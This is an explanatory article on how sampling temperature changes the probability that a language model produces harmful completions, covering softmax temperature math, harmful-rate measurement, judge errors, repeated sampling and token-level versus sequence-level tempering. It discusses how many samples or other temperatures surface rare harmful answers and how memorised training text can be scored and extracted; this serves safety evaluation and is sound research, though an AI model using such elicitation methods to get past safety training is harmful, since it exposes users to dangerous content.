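# How Sampling Temperature Changes the Probability of Harmful Completions

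## From next-token scores to a harmful rate

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random a language model's output is. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same request, while a high temperature produces more varied answers, including some that would otherwise be very rare. This matters for safety testing because even a model with good safety training sometimes complies with dangerous requests, and temperature partly determines how often.

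A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a two-step loop. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling scheme then picks one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. The loop repeats until the scheme picks a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The completion is the text generated after the prompt.

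### Dividing the scores by T

The probabilities start out as raw scores. At each step the model computes one score per token, the token's logit, which may be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Temperature sampling first divides every logit z by a positive number T:

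pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the division changes nothing. Some papers multiply by the inverse temperature β = 1/T instead, which is the same operation.

Raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and renormalising gives the same numbers and is often handier. Let Z be the softmax total at T = 1, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z. Raising this to the power 1/T gives exp(zᵢ/T) divided by Z^(1/T). That divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels when the new values are scaled to add up to 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the calculation can therefore be done from the probabilities alone, without the logits.

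Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "Sorry", "Well" and "Sure", and their logits at the first step of an answer to a dangerous request are 2.77, 1.39 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives weights of 16, 4 and 1 after rounding, so the probabilities at T = 1 are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. Each weight becomes its square root at T = 2, giving 4, 2 and 1, and its square at T = 0.5, giving 256, 16 and 1.

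| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.77 | 93.8% | 76.2% | 57.1% |
| Well | 1.39 | 5.9% | 19.0% | 28.6% |
| Sure | 0 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 14.3% |

The tokens are in the same order in every column because dividing two logits by the same positive T cannot change which is larger. Temperature does change the ratio between their probabilities. If a token's logit is d below the highest one (d is its logit gap), its probability is exp(−d/T) times that of the top token. "Sure" has a gap of 2.77, so it is 256 times less likely than "Sorry" at T = 0.5, 16 times less likely at T = 1 and 4 times less likely at T = 2.

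The table also shows the probabilities evening out as T rises, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that this happens at any single step, whatever the logits. Their first measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example it goes from 0.36 bits to 0.96 to 1.38, against a maximum of 1.58 for three tokens. The proof is short. Let Z(β) be the sum of exp(βzⱼ) and E[z] the average logit of a token drawn at inverse temperature β. Substituting the softmax formula into H gives log Z(β) − βE[z]. The derivative of log Z(β) with respect to β is E[z], and the derivative of E[z] is the variance of the logit. Two terms cancel, which leaves

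dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

A variance is never negative, so entropy cannot rise with β and therefore cannot fall as T rises. It stays constant only if all the logits are equal.

Entropy is one measure among many, and a distribution could in principle look more spread out on one and less on another. Mattei and Loureiro rule this out with a stronger result, which they trace to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1965. The distribution at a lower temperature *majorises* the one at a higher temperature: its most likely token has at least as much probability, and so do its two most likely tokens together, its three most likely, and so on down the list. In the example the top token's share falls from 93.8% to 76.2% to 57.1%, and the top two tokens' share from 99.6% to 95.2% to 85.7%. (The preprint words its definition of majorisation the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is right.)

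The guarantee covers only one step, with the preceding text held fixed, and does not extend to whole completions. More spread can also make a harmful opening either more or less likely, depending on the model's logits. If "Sure" is the token that opens a harmful answer, raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 2 multiplies its probability by almost 40. For a model with the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" swapped, the same increase makes the harmful opening less likely.

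Decoding has other settings besides temperature. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step. Temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero, unless tokens tie for the highest score. Truncation rules such as top-k, top-p and min-p set the probability of some tokens to zero at each step and renormalise the probabilities of the remaining tokens, called the kept set.

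### From tokens to completions

The probability of a whole completion y₁, y₂, …, y_L in answer to a prompt x is a product with one factor per step:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Each factor is conditional on all the tokens before it. If the model samples "Sure" instead of "Sorry" as the first token, it computes different logits at every later step. Ordinary temperature sampling applies T separately to each factor, through a softmax with its own normalizing total.

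A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A completion of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. There are exceptions. For example, Hayes and colleagues found a 50-token passage of training text that the open model Pythia 12B reproduced with probability 16.2% when sampling at T = 1 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. But any particular harmful answer or refusal is usually very improbable, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all harmful answers, or of all refusals.

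### The harmful set and its probability

For a given prompt, the harmful set consists of all the completions that a stated judge labels harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. The harmful rate r is the total probability of that set:

r(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every y in the harmful set

The harmful rate is the chance that a single completion, drawn under stated settings, counts as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where it can apply to any specified behaviour. With the judge and the length limit fixed, the set of harmful completions is the same at every temperature T, because its definition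 does not include temperature. Changing T only moves probability into or out of that set.

In the three-token example, suppose that at T = 1 an answer that opens with "Sorry" is harmful one time in a thousand, one that opens with "Well" one time in ten, and one that opens with "Sure" nine times in ten. Then r = 0.762 × 0.001 + 0.190 × 0.1 + 0.048 × 0.9, or about 6.3%, and more than two thirds of it comes from "Sure", the least likely opening. Changing the temperature changes the three opening probabilities as shown in the table, but it also changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so the table alone does not give the rate at T = 2.

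For a set of prompts, the harmful rate is the average of r(x) over the set. This average can hide enormous differences between prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.4 in ten million for Llama-3.1-8B on one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. They then had another model paraphrase the question 25 times. The paraphrase with the highest rate meant much the same thing as the original, but its rate was 1.4 in a thousand.

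A harmful rate is well defined only when its settings are specified. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the response as a function of the prompt and configuration parameters, including the system prompt, temperature, decoding scheme and maximum number of tokens. The *HarmBench* paper (2024) showed that the number of generated tokens could change measured success rates by up to 30% when the judge only looked for certain phrases, so it fixed the length at 512 tokens. It also assumed greedy decoding, so its figures describe one completion per test case rather than a distribution over completions.

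The judge matters at least as much. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests, then had a single judge model label them under twelve differently worded instructions that shared one definition of harm. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on the same responses. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell which wording was most accurate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared eight evaluators with a single human annotator on 520 Llama-3 responses. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the annotator's labels gave 5.0%. The evaluator with the highest rate flagged 34 responses that the annotator did not, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

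When harmful completions are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the harmful completions it catches. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r), where r is the true harmful rate, TPR is the share of harmful completions that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and most of that comes from false alarms. TPR and FPR may both change with temperature, since sampling at high temperatures produces stranger text. They mention an earlier jailbreak study whose judge counted some answers containing only an end-of-text or unknown-token marker as harmful, until those answers were filtered out. A curve of measured rate against temperature may therefore partly reflect the judge's errors.

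### At least one in n

Many studies draw several completions per prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of them is harmful. They often report the result under the same name as the one-draw figure, attack success rate, but it is a different quantity. If one draw is harmful with probability r, it is harmless with probability 1 − r, and n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one harmful completion is therefore

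1 − (1 − r)^n

Chouldechova and colleagues work this out for a published attack that drew 392 responses to each request. If a prompt has a harmful rate of 1%, the probability of at least one harmful response in 392 draws is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The study that published the attack compared its figure with that of a rival attack that got only one draw.

When the draws answer different prompts, each asked once, the chance of at least one harmful completion is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. Both chances differ from the expected number of harmful completions, which is n × r when the rates are equal. The chance is close to n × r when n × r is small, but falls further below it as n × r grows. A million queries at a rate of one in a million each will produce one harmful completion on average, but the chance of getting any is about 63%. A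 footnote in the paper by Angell and colleagues equates the two in this case.

In their main experiment, which used 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, a single greedy answer from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at T = 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The 74.0% is compatible with a very low average harmful rate at T = 1, because a request that gets a harmful answer only once in 5,000 samples on average still has an 86% chance of getting at least one in 10,000. The two figures therefore don't show that temperature raises the harmful rate from 1.6% to 74%.

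The average harmful rate across a set of prompts does not determine the at-least-one figure. Suppose that in one set of 100 prompts, each has a harmful rate of 1%, and in another set of 100, one prompt always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. Both sets average 1%. After 392 draws per prompt, about 98 prompts in the first set will have produced at least one harmful answer, compared with exactly one in the second. A temperature change that only redistributes risk among prompts can therefore change the at-least-one figure a lot without changing the average harmful rate.

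Repeated sampling also compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions, then after 392 draws per prompt it will have flagged at least one completion for 98% of the prompts that never get a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar effect from repeating unchanged requests many times. The apparent success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model graded the answers. An informal manual review put it at 42%. The paper does not establish how many of the extra successes are harmful answers that appear only with repeated sampling, and how many are incoherent text that the grader accepted.

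## How temperature changes the probability of one given completion

This section describes how temperature changes the probability that a model produces one exact completion, chosen in advance. It assumes no truncation, so every token keeps some probability at every step.

### One unlikely opening token

Suppose a model receives a dangerous request and its highest-scoring first token opens a refusal. The token that would open a compliant answer has a logit 9.21 lower. Its probability is exp(−9.21/T) times that of the refusal token, or 10⁻⁸ at T = 0.5, 10⁻⁴ at T = 1 and 10⁻² at T = 2. If all other tokens have negligible probability, these ratios are very nearly its probabilities. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 therefore makes the compliant opening about 10,000 times more likely, and raising it from 1 to 2 makes it about another 100 times more likely.

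If there were only two tokens, the compliant token's probability would keep rising with temperature towards one half. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens, which also gain probability. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the size that Hayes and colleagues give for Llama, and the other 31,998 all lie 30 logits below the refusal token. At T = 1 their combined probability is about three in a billion. At T = 4 each is still about 180 times less likely than the compliant token, but together they have 94% of the probability. The compliant token's probability rises from 1.0% at T = 2 to a maximum of about 2.2% near T = 2.7, then falls to 0.5% at T = 4. These numbers are only illustrative, because real logits are not clustered like this, but even a single token's probability can rise and then fall as temperature increases.

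### The slope and the curvature

For a whole completion, write zₜ(yₜ) for the logit of its t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and Zₜ(β) for the softmax total at that step. The log of the completion's probability at inverse temperature β = 1/T is a sum with one term per step:

log P(y; β) = Σₜ [β zₜ(yₜ) − log Zₜ(β)]

*NICE FACT* (2026), a paper on how vision-language models reason about physics, gives the same sum with T in place of β. The logits in this sum do not depend on temperature, because the completion is fixed and the text before each token is therefore the same at every T.

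The derivative of log Zₜ(β) is the average logit of a token drawn at that step, as in the entropy proof above. Differentiating the sum therefore gives

d log P / dβ = Σₜ [zₜ(yₜ) − E_β(zₜ)]

where E_β(zₜ) is that average at inverse temperature β. Each step contributes the chosen token's logit minus the average logit. Since β = 1/T, the slope in T is this sum multiplied by −1/T². Raising the temperature slightly makes the completion more likely if its logits add up to less than the averages do, and less likely if they add up to more.

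In the 9.21 example at T = 1, the refusal token has nearly all the probability, so the average logit is almost exactly that token's logit. The compliant opening's logit is 9.21 below the average, so the slope of its log-probability with respect to T is about +9.21. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the opening's probability by 2.3.

Differentiating again removes the chosen logits, which are constants, and leaves only the derivative of the averages, which is the variance of the logit, again as in the entropy proof:

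d² log P / dβ² = −Σₜ Var_β(zₜ)

Variances are never negative, so the log-probability is a concave function of β: its slope can only fall as β increases. Unless the logits are all equal at every step, the slope falls strictly, and it can cross zero only once. The completion's probability therefore has at most one peak in β. It also has at most one peak in T, because replacing β with 1/T reverses and stretches the horizontal axis without changing the order of the heights along it. (Plotted against T, the curve need not be concave. It can flatten out at high temperatures, for example.)

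### Three kinds of completion

Since the slope in β only falls, its values at the two extremes determine the shape of the whole curve. As T approaches zero, β grows without limit and the average logit at each step approaches the highest one, so the slope approaches minus the sum of the completion's logit gaps. As T grows without limit, β approaches zero, all tokens become equally likely, and the average logit at each step becomes the plain average over the vocabulary.

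A greedy completion consists entirely of top-scoring tokens, so its logit gaps are all zero. Its slope in β is positive at every finite β and approaches zero as β grows, so its probability always falls as T rises. Mattei and Loureiro prove the equivalent result for classifiers: if a classifier's top choice is correct on every example, the probability it gives to the correct labels keeps increasing as the temperature goes to zero.

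At the other extreme are completions whose logits add up to no more than the plain vocabulary averages. These only gain probability as T rises, because the slope in β is zero or negative at the high-temperature end and negative everywhere else. In the earlier three-token example, "Sure" has the lowest logit and "Well" has exactly the average one, and both probabilities rise towards one third. The preprint's classifier result, that a single wrong top choice guarantees a unique best β, does not always hold in this case. If the only example has two possible labels and the correct one is less likely, the correct label's probability keeps rising towards one half as T rises and never reaches a maximum.

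The probability of every other completion rises and then falls as the temperature T increases. It approaches zero as T does, because the completion contains at least one token that was not the top choice. It also falls at very high temperatures, because the completion's logits add up to more than the unweighted average logits do. The probability peaks at the temperature where the completion's logits have the same sum as the probability-weighted average logits.

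As temperature goes to infinity, every token's probability approaches 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the probability of a completion of L tokens approaches V^(−L). For 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, this is about 10⁻²²⁵. If a completion's probability only increases with temperature, it never exceeds this limit, so the completion is never more likely than if someone picked its tokens uniformly at random.

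If a completion's probability is above V^(−L) at some temperature, it must fall once T is high enough, because it approaches V^(−L) as T increases. Almost any coherent answer that a model produces at ordinary temperatures has a probability well above V^(−L). A completion whose probability is below V^(−L) at T = 1 can still peak at some higher temperature.

### A worked example with six tokens

Suppose that a model has two possible tokens at each step and that a compliant completion has six tokens. The first has a logit 2 below the alternative, which opens a refusal. Each of the other five has a logit 3 above its alternative, since a compliant answer is easy to continue once it has begun. With two tokens, a logit difference of d gives the leading token a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), so the completion's probability is

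P(T) = 1/(1 + exp(2/T)) × [1/(1 + exp(−3/T))]⁵

| T | Opening token | Next five tokens together | Whole completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 78.4% | 9.3% |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 53.0% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Each increase in temperature makes the completion's opening token more likely and its other five tokens less likely. At low temperatures, the opening token is the main limit on the completion's probability, so its gain outweighs the other tokens' losses and the completion becomes more likely. At high temperatures, the combined losses outweigh the opening token's gain, and the completion becomes less likely.

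The slope formula gives the temperature at which the completion is most likely. At T = 1, the opening token's logit is 1.76 below the average for its step, and each later token's is 0.14 above. These differences add up to about −1.05, so lowering β (raising T) makes the completion more likely. The sum is positive at T = 2 and zero at about T = 1.42, where the completion has a probability of 11.1%.

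The probability peaks at a lower temperature if the answer is longer. With 50 easy tokens after the opening instead of five, the probability is 1.6% at T = 0.5, peaks at 2.7% near T = 0.69, and falls to 1.1% at T = 1 and 0.04% at T = 1.5. The peak shifts because each extra top-scoring token adds a positive term to the slope in β, which moves the peak to a higher β and so to a lower temperature. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 therefore makes the short completion more likely but the long one nearly 30 times less likely, even though both have the same opening token.

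### Surprising openings and ordinary continuations

A sampled answer contains a mixture of top-scoring and lower-scoring tokens, so it usually differs from the long example. The slope has a second form that helps here. A token's surprisal is minus the log of its probability, which is large for an unlikely token, and its average over draws at one step is that step's entropy. Writing the logits in terms of log-probabilities turns the slope into

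d log P / dT = (1/T) × (total surprisal − total entropy)

with both totals taken over the steps of the completion, at temperature T. Mattei and Loureiro derive an equivalent expression for classifiers. A small increase in temperature helps a completion whose tokens are, in total, more surprising than an average draw at the same steps would be.

For text sampled at temperature T, surprisal equals entropy on average, so the slope at T averages zero. A long sampled text is therefore usually most probable near the temperature that produced it. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, uses this to estimate a text's temperature by finding the T at which the text's logits and the average logits have equal sums. He generated 200-token texts with a range of small and medium models, at temperatures from 0.001 to about 2.4. For most models, the estimate was close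 to the true temperature in the middle of the range. It was inaccurate at low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text and so can't be distinguished, and at high temperatures, for reasons he could not explain.

The same calculation gives a peak temperature for text that people wrote. Mikhaylovskiy estimated this temperature for 300 texts from each of nine datasets, using the base version of Qwen3 14B, which has no instruction tuning. The averages were 0.92 for Python code, 1.06 for Wikipedia text, 1.10 for jokes and 1.01 for HH RLHF, a set of conversations from research on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The standard deviations across individual texts, 0.15 for code and 0.10 for jokes, were larger than some of the differences between these averages. We also can't infer from these figures where a harmful answer would peak in a model that refuses harmful requests,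 because a base model has not learned to make the first token of such an answer unlikely.

Suppose 200 more tokens follow the compliant opening with a gap of 9.21, and the logit variance at each step is 2. Suppose also that the surprisal of those 200 tokens equals their entropy at T = 1, as it would on average if the model had sampled them at that temperature. The opening then contributes about −9.21 to the slope in β, the other tokens contribute nothing, and the curvature is −200 × 2 = −400. Near β = 1, the log-probability is approximately a parabola with its peak at β = 1 − 9.21/400, or about T = 1.02. The completion is 11% more likely at the peak than at T = 1. On the same approximation, at T = 1.2 it is less than one-fiftieth as likely as at T = 1.

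The gain is tiny compared with that of the opening, which becomes 100 times more likely between T = 1 and T = 2. The difference arises because a particular 200-token continuation is one of a vast number that could follow the same opening, and at higher temperatures more of the probability goes to the others. Many of those may also be harmful, so the harmful rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful completions, doesn't necessarily fall when one of them becomes less likely.

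### Scoring a known text in one pass

Nobody has to sample a completion to find its probability. If the text is known, the calculation is as follows:

1. Run the model once over the prompt followed by the completion. At each position, the model computes logits for the next token from the actual tokens before it, whatever it would have sampled itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing.
2. Divide the logits by T and apply the softmax at each position.
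3. Take the log of the probability of the token that actually comes next, and add these logs up over the completion.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the same logits gives the completion's probability at another temperature, so a single run of the model is enough to draw the entire curve, including its slope and peak. If the completion is a complete answer rather than the beginning of a longer one, the stop token counts as its last token.

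Researchers who study memorisation use this method to measure how readily a model reproduces passages from its training data. Hayes and colleagues typically give a model 50 tokens of a passage and compute the probability of the next 50. To check the method, they drew 1,000 samples from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed probabilities. They also point out that temperature and truncation only change how the logits are processed after the model computes them, so trying other settings takes little compute.

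The passage that Pythia 12B reproduced with a probability of 16.2% is an example of a completion whose probability rises and then falls as temperature increases. Every token in it was the model's top choice except the 37th, which was the second choice. Greedy decoding picks a different 37th token and so never produces the passage, even though the passage as a whole is more likely than the text greedy decoding produces instead. Without truncation, the passage's probability would approach zero at both very low and very high temperatures. The 16.2% figure includes the effect of truncation, so it isn't exactly a point on the untruncated curve.

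Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They scored overlapping passages from 200 books under 14 models, with the same top-40 truncation at T = 1. For Llama 3.1 70B, 50-token passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43.26% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with 0.08% for Pythia 12B. A probability of 50% is very high for a passage of that length, since it requires the tokens to average about 98.6% each (geometric mean).

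The argument about greedy completions also applies to these passages. If a product of probabilities is at least one half, each factor must be at least one half, and no other token can be more likely than one with at least half the probability. Every passage counted in the 43.26% therefore consists of top-scoring tokens. Lowering the temperature would make each of these passages more likely, so the 50% coverage figure would either stay the same or rise.

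Lowering the temperature can also make rarer passages less likely to appear. In experiments with Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails, Hayes and colleagues generally found less extraction at lower temperatures, though the ranking of temperatures depended on how many samples they allowed and what probability of success they required. They explain that changing the temperature can raise or lower a token's probability. The two results are compatible because drawing many samples gives passages with one or two unlikely tokens a chance to appear, and low temperatures reduce the probability of those passages most.

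Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, use the slope to try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. One of their scores is the change in the text's log-probability when the temperature rises slightly, averaged over the first occurrence of each token. A higher value counts as evidence that the model trained on the text. They use temperature only for analysis, and the model does not generate anything.

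Hayes and colleagues suggest extending their method from memorised passages to harmful target texts. This would give the exact probability of any harmful completion that a tester can write down, even one too rare to turn up in millions of samples. The harmful rate would still be unknown, because there are far too many harmful completions to score one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 1.6 million variants that differ from it by at most one token.

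Testers without access to the logits can miscalculate a completion's probability. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the log-probabilities that modern inference software returns can come from the distribution before temperature scaling, not the one it sampled from. Adding them up then gives the completion's probability at T = 1, even if the software sampled it at T = 0.7.

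Converting that figure exactly to another temperature requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, because the softmax total depends on all of them. Many interfaces return only a short list of the most likely tokens. The missing tokens matter little when T is below 1, since unlikely tokens then become even less likely, but they can ruin the estimate when T is above 1. Suppose the top token has a probability of 99.9% and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 32,000 others. Setting T = 2 replaces each probability with its square root before renormalisation, which gives the top token a weight of about 1 and the others a combined weight of about 5.7. The others' combined probability therefore rises from 0.1% to about 85%, and a list of the 20 most likely tokens would miss nearly all of it.

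## Why token-by-token temperature differs from tempering whole completions

To apply temperature T to a single token, raise each possible token's T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. Sequence-level tempering does the same with the T = 1 probabilities of whole completions. This generally gives different probabilities from the token-by-token temperature that deployed models use. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent.

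### Many normalisers or one

Let P(y) be the probability of a completion y at T = 1, leaving the prompt out of the notation, and let β = 1/T as before. At each step, token-by-token temperature raises the chosen token's probability to the power β and divides by a normaliser

Nₜ = Σ p(v | earlier tokens)^β, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Multiplying the steps together gives

P_token(y) = P(y)^β / (N₁ × N₂ × … × N_L)

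Sequence-level tempering has the same numerator but a single constant underneath:

P_seq(y) = P(y)^β / C, where C is the sum of P(y′)^β over all completions y′

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between renormalising at every position and renormalising once over complete answers. Renormalising once divides every completion by the same constant C, whereas renormalising at every position divides each completion by a product of normalisers that depend on the preceding tokens. Two completions that differ in their first token can therefore be divided by different products. The methods agree at T = 1, where every normaliser is 1, and for completions of a single token.

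The normaliser N at each step measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. If one token has all the probability, N is 1 at any temperature. If n tokens are equally likely, N is n^(1−β), which is 1/n at T = 0.5 and √n at T = 2. Below T = 1, token-by-token temperature divides by a small number wherever the model is uncertain, so it favours completions that pass through uncertain steps more than sequence-level tempering does. Above T = 1, it makes those completions relatively less likely.

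Small differences between normalisers compound over a long completion. Suppose two 200-token completions are equally likely at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 every normaliser is 0.8 along the first and 0.7 along the second. Sequence-level tempering keeps them equally likely. Token-by-token temperature makes the second, which has flatter next-token distributions, about 400 billion times more likely, because (0.8/0.7)^200 is about 4 × 10¹¹.

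### A two-token example

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues work through a case with two tokens, a and b, and completions two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. After b, a and b are equally likely.

Setting T = 0.5 squares every probability before normalising. The normaliser for the first token is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For the second token, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. The product of the two normalisers is 0.4264 for completions that start with a and 0.26 for those that start with b.

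| Completion | T = 1 | Squared | Product of normalisers | Token-by-token, T = 0.5 | Sequence-level, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 54% | 0.2916 | 0.4264 | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| ab | 6% | 0.0036 | 0.4264 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| ba | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.2600 | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| bb | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.2600 | 15.4% | 10.7% |

Completions that start with b have a total probability of 0.4 at T = 1. Token-by-token temperature reduces this to 0.308, and sequence-level tempering to 0.213.

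The gap comes from the order of adding and squaring. At the first step, token-by-token temperature compares 0.6² with 0.4², or 0.36 with 0.16. The 0.6 and 0.4 are already totals over all the completions that start with each token, so the comparison doesn't depend on how many completions there are or how evenly they share the probability. Sequence-level tempering squares each completion's probability before adding, which gives 0.54² + 0.06² = 0.295 for a and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for b. The sum of squares is smaller when a fixed total is split more evenly. Karan and Du describe the general difference as a sum of powers (sequence-level tempering) versus a power of sums (token-by-token temperature).

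Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, turn this into an exact formula. It uses the Rényi entropy of order β, defined as H_β = log(Σ q^β)/(1 − β), where the q are the T = 1 probabilities of the possible continuations after a given token. Like ordinary entropy, it is larger when the continuations share the probability more evenly, and for n equally likely continuations it is log n. For any two candidate tokens a and b at the same step,

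(odds of a against b, sequence-level) / (odds of a against b, token-by-token) = exp[(1 − β)(H_β after a − H_β after b)]

The result is stated for β above 1 (temperatures below 1), but the same algebra applies at higher temperatures. If one token leads to n equally likely continuations and another leads to just one, the odds of choosing the first token over the second differ between the two methods by a factor of n at T = 0.5 and √n at T = 2.

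At low temperature, token-by-token sampling can make an answer less likely merely because few other answers begin the same way. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) describes a model choosing among "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, with 0.1 left for irrelevant answers. If the 0.1 belongs to a single answer with its own first token, sequence-level tempering at T = 0.5 gives each action 32.1%. Token-by-token temperature gives 39.1% to each "tap" action and 19.6% to "close door", because the two "tap" actions share a first token with probability 0.6, and low temperature increases its advantage over "close", which has probability 0.3.

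### One refusal and many ways to comply

Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one fixed refusal 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it produces a compliant opening followed by one of 1,000 equally likely harmful answers. Because every answer after that opening is harmful, the harmful rate under token-by-token temperature equals the probability of the opening at every temperature.

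| T | Harmful rate, token-by-token | Harmful rate, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.0012% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 91.3% |

With sequence-level tempering, the harmful rate depends heavily on how many wordings the harmful answer has. For example, a model at T = 1 might give a refusal a probability of 0.9 and each of 1,000 harmful answers a probability of 0.0001. Tempering at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities, so the harmful answers have a negligible total weight. Tempering at T = 2 takes their square roots, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.01 and all 1,000 together have a weight of 10, compared with 0.95 for the refusal.

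With token-by-token temperature, these figures would be the same with ten wordings or a million. The compliant opening is only nine times less likely than the refusing one, so T = 0.5 does not come close to eliminating harmful answers, even though a single harmful answer is 9,000 times less likely than the refusal.

### When greedy decoding misses the most probable completion

The refusals can also be more varied than the harmful answers. Suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely refusals. The other has probability 0.4 and leads to one particular harmful answer with probability 0.9 and one particular harmless answer with probability 0.1. Each refusal then has probability 0.06, and the harmful answer is the most probable completion, at 0.36.

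Greedy decoding never produces it. The refusal opening has the higher probability at the first step, so greedy decoding takes it and then outputs one of the refusals (which one depends on how the software breaks ties). The two kinds of tempering move the harmful rate in opposite directions as T falls from 1:

| T | Harmful rate, token-by-token | Harmful rate, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | over 99.9% |
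| 0.25 | 16.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.4% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 33.7% | 18.5% |

As T approaches zero, sequence-level tempering concentrates on the most probable completion, which here is harmful, while token-by-token temperature approaches greedy decoding and produces only refusals. Swapping the "harmful" and "refusal" labels gives a model that complies under greedy decoding even though its most probable completion is a refusal. So knowing a model's most probable completion isn't enough to tell whether a low temperature is safe.

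Karan and Du give a smaller example in which the less likely of two first tokens leads to the most probable sequence. (Their four probabilities add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but dividing each by 0.9 corrects this without changing the comparison.) The memorised Pythia 12B passage that greedy decoding misses is an example from a real model. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) extends the point to truncation rules such as top-p, which also modify the next-token distribution one step at a time and so do not generally select the most probable whole sequences either.

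### Sampling from the sequence-level distribution

Deployed systems use token-by-token temperature because it takes little computation. Each normaliser is a sum over one vocabulary, using numbers the model has already computed. Tempering whole completions requires the constant C, which is a sum over every possible completion. There are about 10²²⁵ of these if completions have 50 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000. A token's probability under whole-completion tempering also depends on everything that could follow it, so the next-token probabilities alone aren't enough to calculate it.

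Shih and colleagues called the usual method myopic temperature scaling and proposed long horizon temperature scaling as an alternative. They fine-tune the model on text, giving each text a training weight proportional to P(y)^(β−1). Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model then approximates tempering whole completions from the original model. It is not exact because they clip extreme weights and look only a limited number of tokens ahead. On a multiple-choice analogy task, GPT-2's accuracy was 10% higher with this method than with ordinary temperature scaling.

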